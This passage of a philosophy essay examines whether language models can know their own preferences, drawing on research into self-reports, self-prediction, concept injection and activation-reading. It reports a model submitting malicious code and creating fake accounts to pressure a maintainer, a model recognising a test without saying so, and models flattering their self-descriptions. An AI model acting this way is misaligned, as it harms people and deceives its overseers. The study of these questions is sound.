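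It is also unclear whose preferences these are. The model chooses on behalf of Samsa, so it might be like a valet who has learned from long practice what his employer likes, and can state those tastes accurately without sharing them.

### Could the report come from a stored fact?

Training a model to choose quiet machines for Samsa might also store in it the fact that Samsa hates noise, and the model might later repeat this fact without drawing on whatever produces its choices. Singh and colleagues mention that Plunkett's own paper allows for this. Similarly, someone who knows his blood type from a card in his wallet gives the right answer, but he would give the same answer if his blood type changed.

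A language model processes text in a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of what they had added to the models in training mattered for choosing and for reporting. In 32 models that reported accurately, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In 32 that chose equally well but reported badly, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. On a scale where 1 means the two tasks used the same parts in the same proportions, the accurate models averaged .34 and the inaccurate ones .08. In another model, with 40 layers, the researchers got more accurate reports by training only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if training stores it in a layer early enough for the model's existing machinery for verbal reports to use it.

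This makes it less likely that the accurate models keep separate records for choosing and for reporting, but they could still use a single stored fact for both. That would not obviously be a defect. If the same state makes a model choose quiet machines and report a dislike of noise, then the report comes from what produces the choices. Bar-On's account of avowals requires something like this.

The objection is more serious for someone who thinks that self-knowledge requires an inner scanner of the sort Armstrong described. Singh and colleagues say this is the claim they are attacking. They accept that a system could more easily know itself through Carruthers's self-interpretation or Byrne's transparent rules.

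### Descriptions that would fit any model

Nobody deliberately gave language models most of their tendencies, and the models' reports about these tendencies are much less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine tests. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, in each of various academic subjects. One model wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

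The researchers compared these predictions with others that did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with what it did |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the test | .04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the test questions | .24 |
| Its prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | .28 |
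| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | .35 |
| How other models behaved | .53 |

Seeing the test questions improved the models' predictions, but asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. The models differed in their behaviour, especially in tests where they acted as agents under a set of rules, so there were differences that self-knowledge could have captured. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some of its predictions, but it also changed how the model behaved, so the predictions partly described its behaviour before the training.

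*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with personality questionnaires. The models' scores correlated on average at only .09 with human ratings of their behaviour. Raters saw stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' own answers about their guardedness correlated at −.14 with those ratings.

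These results are good evidence against using a model's self-description to predict its behaviour, but weaker evidence about whether the model could know what it wants. Jim can say at once that he wants tea, but he might still be bad at predicting how often he would give in to a pushy colleague, for the reasons Gertler gave.

Felix Binder and colleagues obtained a more favourable result, described in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). Binder's team trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, so it seems to have used something not in the records. Singh and colleagues point out that the model may have been simulating itself, in effect working out what it would do by starting to do it. People do this too, like Peterson's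 woman who imagines ordering the soufflé.

Even an accurate answer to a direct question may have little influence on what a model does during a task. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

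### Noticing that something has changed

Other experiments change a model's internal state directly and then ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a method called "concept injection". Lindsey recorded the activity inside Anthropic's Claude models while they processed text about a concept, subtracted the activity that neutral text produced, and added the difference to a model's activity on another occasion. After an injection that represented text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. At the best settings, the two most capable models noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

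However, detecting an injected concept and naming it may depend on different things. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen, detected up to 54 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time. In 30 trials without an injection, it never reported one. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. They conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is.

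The models may not be detecting that the change was internal. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used only the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without intervening on its internal activity. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at one setting, an injection also led Qwen to report in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

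A vague signal of this kind would not amount to knowing what one wants. Katherine did not know at first what to make of the words in her head either, but she could then examine what attracted her, whereas Qwen mostly went on to output "apple".

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to desire because it concerns what a model meant to do. The experimenters inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When they asked about it, Claude said it was an accident. If they had also injected a representation of bread earlier, Claude accepted the word as intended. So its answer depended on its internal state as well as on the text. But the experimenters had supplied both the word and the state, so Claude was wrong to claim the word as its own, just as people were wrong to defend a photograph as their choice when they had not chosen it.

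### Reading internal activity

An observer who can inspect these internal states does not need to rely on reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has become more urgent because observers have usually monitored models by reading their answers and written reasoning, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

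Researchers can read a model's internal activity by translating it into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state and another to rebuild the state from the description, rewarding the pair more the closer the rebuilt state was to the original. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. Someone who watched only its behaviour could have mistaken good conduct during a test for a settled aim.

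The training rewards descriptions for helping the copy rebuild the state, whether or not they are true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team has also found it difficult to explain fully how a model works, and has turned to work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

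Even a perfect translation of a model's internal activity would not be enough to identify its goals. A model that is summarising a thriller will represent a plan to poison someone, so the translation would mention poison. This would not show that the model wants to poison anyone, just as the sentence about giraffes in Andi's brain did not show that she believed it. We would also need to know what the representation does, including whether it affects the model's choices once it has finished with the thriller.

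The program that always chooses A raises the same problem. Suppose we look inside and find that it computes a number for each option, that B's number is higher, and that it takes the option with the lower number. We could say that it likes B and has a faulty rule for choosing, or we could equally well say that the number measures how much it dislikes each option and the program is working correctly. Nothing inside the program labels the number as liking or disliking. If we also found that the program made plans to get B, and changed its rule whenever it learned that the rule had kept it from getting B, it would be much more reasonable to say that it had wanted B. Looking inside therefore helps mainly because it shows more of what a state does than the program's choices alone.

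### How much depends on consciousness or agency?

Inferring goals from behaviour is much the same problem with a person as with a program, whether or not the program is conscious. Different goals can produce the same behaviour, and the observer has to assume something about the agent's competence. An agent's report of what it wants is useful evidence if whatever produces its choices also produces the report. We usually take this for granted with people, and their behaviour confirms it, as when Jim drinks the tea, but researchers have to establish it for each sort of report a model makes.

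Atkinson's accurate models also bear on Peterson's puzzle about how anyone could know a disposition from the inside. They could report a disposition that training had given them without seeing any of their earlier choices and, as far as we know, without feeling drawn to anything. This is some help to strict dispositionalists, because it shows that a system can report a disposition accurately without first observing it in its own behaviour. But it doesn't solve the puzzle, because a correlation of .83 is well short of the security Peterson has in mind, and an accurate report may not be knowledge.

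Peterson's own solution does depend on consciousness, since a system that feels nothing can't know its goals as felt attractions. So does Smithies and Weiss's view that desire involves finding a prospect appealing. A model's statement that it feels drawn to something is poor evidence that it does, because it learned to write from people who often say such things.

Moran's account assumes an agent who can make up his mind and state the resulting attitude as his own. With a language model, it is hard to say what that agent is. One set of weights can hold the preferences of 100 characters. A model that reports Samsa's dislike of noise may never have had that dislike itself, so it is not estranged from it in the way Moran's woman in therapy is estranged from her feeling. In Smallville the goal belonged to the whole system, since the same language model would have planned a funeral if someone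 had replaced the sentence about the party with one about a funeral.

A person has peculiar access to his own desires, which is a way of knowing them that others can't use because they can't be him. But if a model predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself, anyone with a copy of the model can run the same simulation.
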